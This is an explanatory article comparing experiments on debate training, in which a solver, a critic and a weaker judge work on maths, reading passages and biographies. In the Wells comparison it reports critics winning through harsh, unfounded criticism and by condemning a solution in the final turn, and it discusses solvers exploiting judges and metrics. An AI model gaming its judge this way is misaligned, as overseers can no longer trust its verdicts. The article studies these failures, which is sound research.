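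Another experiment suggests that the critic was better at evaluating solutions than at persuading the judge. The researchers trained it with an answer key against a fixed solver. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have tended to keep its initial verdict. The case for debate assumes that true criticism has an advantage, but in this experiment the ability to classify solutions correctly did not make the critic persuasive.

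Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry more about the critic being silly than about it being dishonest. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic can lie as long as the solver learns to be right. But the same model played both solver and critic, and half of its training taught it to argue that solutions were wrong, whether or not they were. The published experiments do not test whether this habit affects the model in other tasks.

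### A similar experiment with a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse because the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded criticism. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

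A solver can improve even while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training favours attempts that receive more reward than other attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones rejects most right solutions, but training still favours being right because right solutions are accepted more often. If the judge accepts 95% of both, that advantage disappears. A critic that misleads the judge into rejecting right solutions may therefore do less harm than a solver that misleads it into accepting wrong ones, at least until the judge rejects almost everything.

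Several differences might explain why the judge remained reliable in one experiment and not in the other. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3 30B on an easier set of problems, most of which it could already solve. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. Some of the model's later gains may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit. The DeepMind model worked on harder problems and did not need such a limit.

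The model and data are probably not the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic also overwhelmed its judge until the researchers limited its words. The rules of the debate may matter at least as much as the model and data. Wells and colleagues used only one random seed for their published comparison, and neither team varied the model, the problems and the length of reasoning one at a time.

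### Selecting winners instead of training them

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker judge, Qwen3.6 35B, scored every combination. The researchers imitated a solver trained to win by drawing n solutions at random and keeping the one the judge scored highest. They imitated a trained critic by keeping the criticism that lowered the score most.

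They did not have to carry out the draws, because a formula gives the result. If N solutions are ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the chance of ending up with the one at rank k is

$$P(k)=\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being drawn in one try and an 18% chance of being drawn at least once in ten. Raising n, the number of draws, for only one side let the researchers see what each player's effort contributed.

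The experiments used 28 questions, divided among programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Solvers that could reason at the length of a whole debate did not do as well as debate on programming and puzzles, so extra text alone did not explain the gains there. On proofs, longer reasoning worked better than debate.

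Selecting the critic's best attacks made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks compared with using an ordinary critic. If this holds generally, the benefit of debate training comes from having a critic, and competition between two improving players adds little.

The DeepMind experiments suggest the opposite. In preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. One possible reason is that a solver in training has thousands of chances to discover what a fixed critic misses, whereas choosing the best of ten solutions to a single question cannot teach the solver a trick that works on every question. Another is that a model that also trains as a critic may learn to find errors in its own solutions. In that case, part of debate's benefit would come from practice at criticism rather than from better verdicts. Training a solver and a critic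 with separate parameters would help distinguish these explanations.

### Debates about written passages

Earlier debate training used questions about stories, where the evidence consists of quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to defend an assigned answer against a copy of itself. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. Arnesen and colleagues report that a 2023 attempt at Anthropic found no significant gain in judges' accuracy.

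The study by Arnesen and colleagues comes closest to measuring how debate training affects the use of evidence. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than before training. A model trained to persuade the same judge without an opponent repeated itself more and used 70% fewer quotations, although the difference in quotations was barely significant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so an opponent gives a debater a reason to find support.

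A debater can quote more without reasoning better. In one published debate about why a family is travelling, a fully trained debater argues that they want to make money, and as evidence quotes the grandfather complaining that "these '23 models" were never any good. The quotation is genuine, but he might say this whatever the purpose of the trip, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. The reward also encouraged the debater on the wrong side to quote more. Judges improved anyway, presumably because the story contained better quotations for the right answer.

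The debaters' replies to each other contributed little, as other comparisons show:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who was wrong half the time | 68% |
| Two advisers for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two advisers side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seeing the evidence for both answers together accounts for most of the difference between 68% and 77%. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, led to verdicts as accurate as two-round debates did. This is stronger evidence for presenting both sides of a question than for having them argue with each other.

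Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and another estimates their probabilities, on the same kind of reading questions. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided which subclaims were true, and the estimator's score depended on how close its probabilities were to those judgments.

Neither player learned much. In the main run, with a 1-billion-parameter model in each role, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover hardly changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage.

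Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through ordinary training. They say the failure was not merely a matter of scale, but they have little evidence for this. They acknowledge that small models, short debates and unreliable rewards probably contributed, and the largest model completed only 120 rounds of training in four days. A model that cannot tell whether a passage supports a simple claim is not yet ready for the harder problems that the protocol is meant to address.

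### A critic that cannot bluff

In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has no judge to persuade, so it has no reason to mislead with capital letters or invented quotations. A model writes a short biography, and the critic names one fact in it that is probably wrong. A program called FactScore then checks that fact against Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

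The idea is that a text is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct, so if a critic reliably finds that claim, the others don't need to be checked. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3 8B.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% |
| Scores from a model that predicts people's preferences | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% |
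| A check of every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% |
| A check of the claim that the critic chose | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% |

The critic's method did slightly better than checking everything, with 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. This is a good reason to use an opponent even when checked answers are available, since it can direct a limited number of checks to where they matter. The resident could likewise ask a friend which of the factory's claims to test first.

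The evidence is narrow. The researchers trained the model on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. FactScore provided the rewards and the final grades, so if the model had learned to exploit the metric's errors, the model's grades would have risen too. The model wrote from memory, so it could succeed by leaving out facts it was unsure of. Omitting uncertain facts is part of concluding no more than the evidence supports, but the model had no sources to compare or conflicting reports to weigh.

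### From proofs to partial evidence

A true objection is unusually decisive in mathematics, because one false step is enough to refute a proof. True objections to other kinds of evidence seldom settle anything. Every set of water tests is based on a limited number of samples, and every laboratory makes some mistakes. A critic could truthfully raise these points against any conclusion about the well, and the judge would have to decide how much they matter. Quibbles rarely won the mathematics debates, but they would be much harder to tell from serious objections in a debate about the well.

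Another problem is that the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues could only accept or reject a final answer. After one positive laboratory test, the resident's best answer is a 50% chance that the factory contaminated the well. A judge would have to decide whether 50% is the right confidence, which is harder than checking whether a number solves an equation.

Elasky and colleagues point out that models lag in fields such as the design of scientific experiments, where training relies largely on experts' labels and other models' ratings. Debate would be most useful in such fields, but none of these teams trained debaters on scientific evidence. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose extending their work to tasks without clear answers and using the judgments of a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of known answers. This would show when a solver had fooled the training judge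 but not the stronger model. It would miss errors that both make, such as counting five copies of a press release as five separate reports.

Researchers could avoid that problem by writing the evidence themselves. They would then know which reports are independent and which are copies, so they could work out how much each one should change a reader's confidence without asking a judge. They could also compare how strongly solvers trained with and without a critic respond to a copy.
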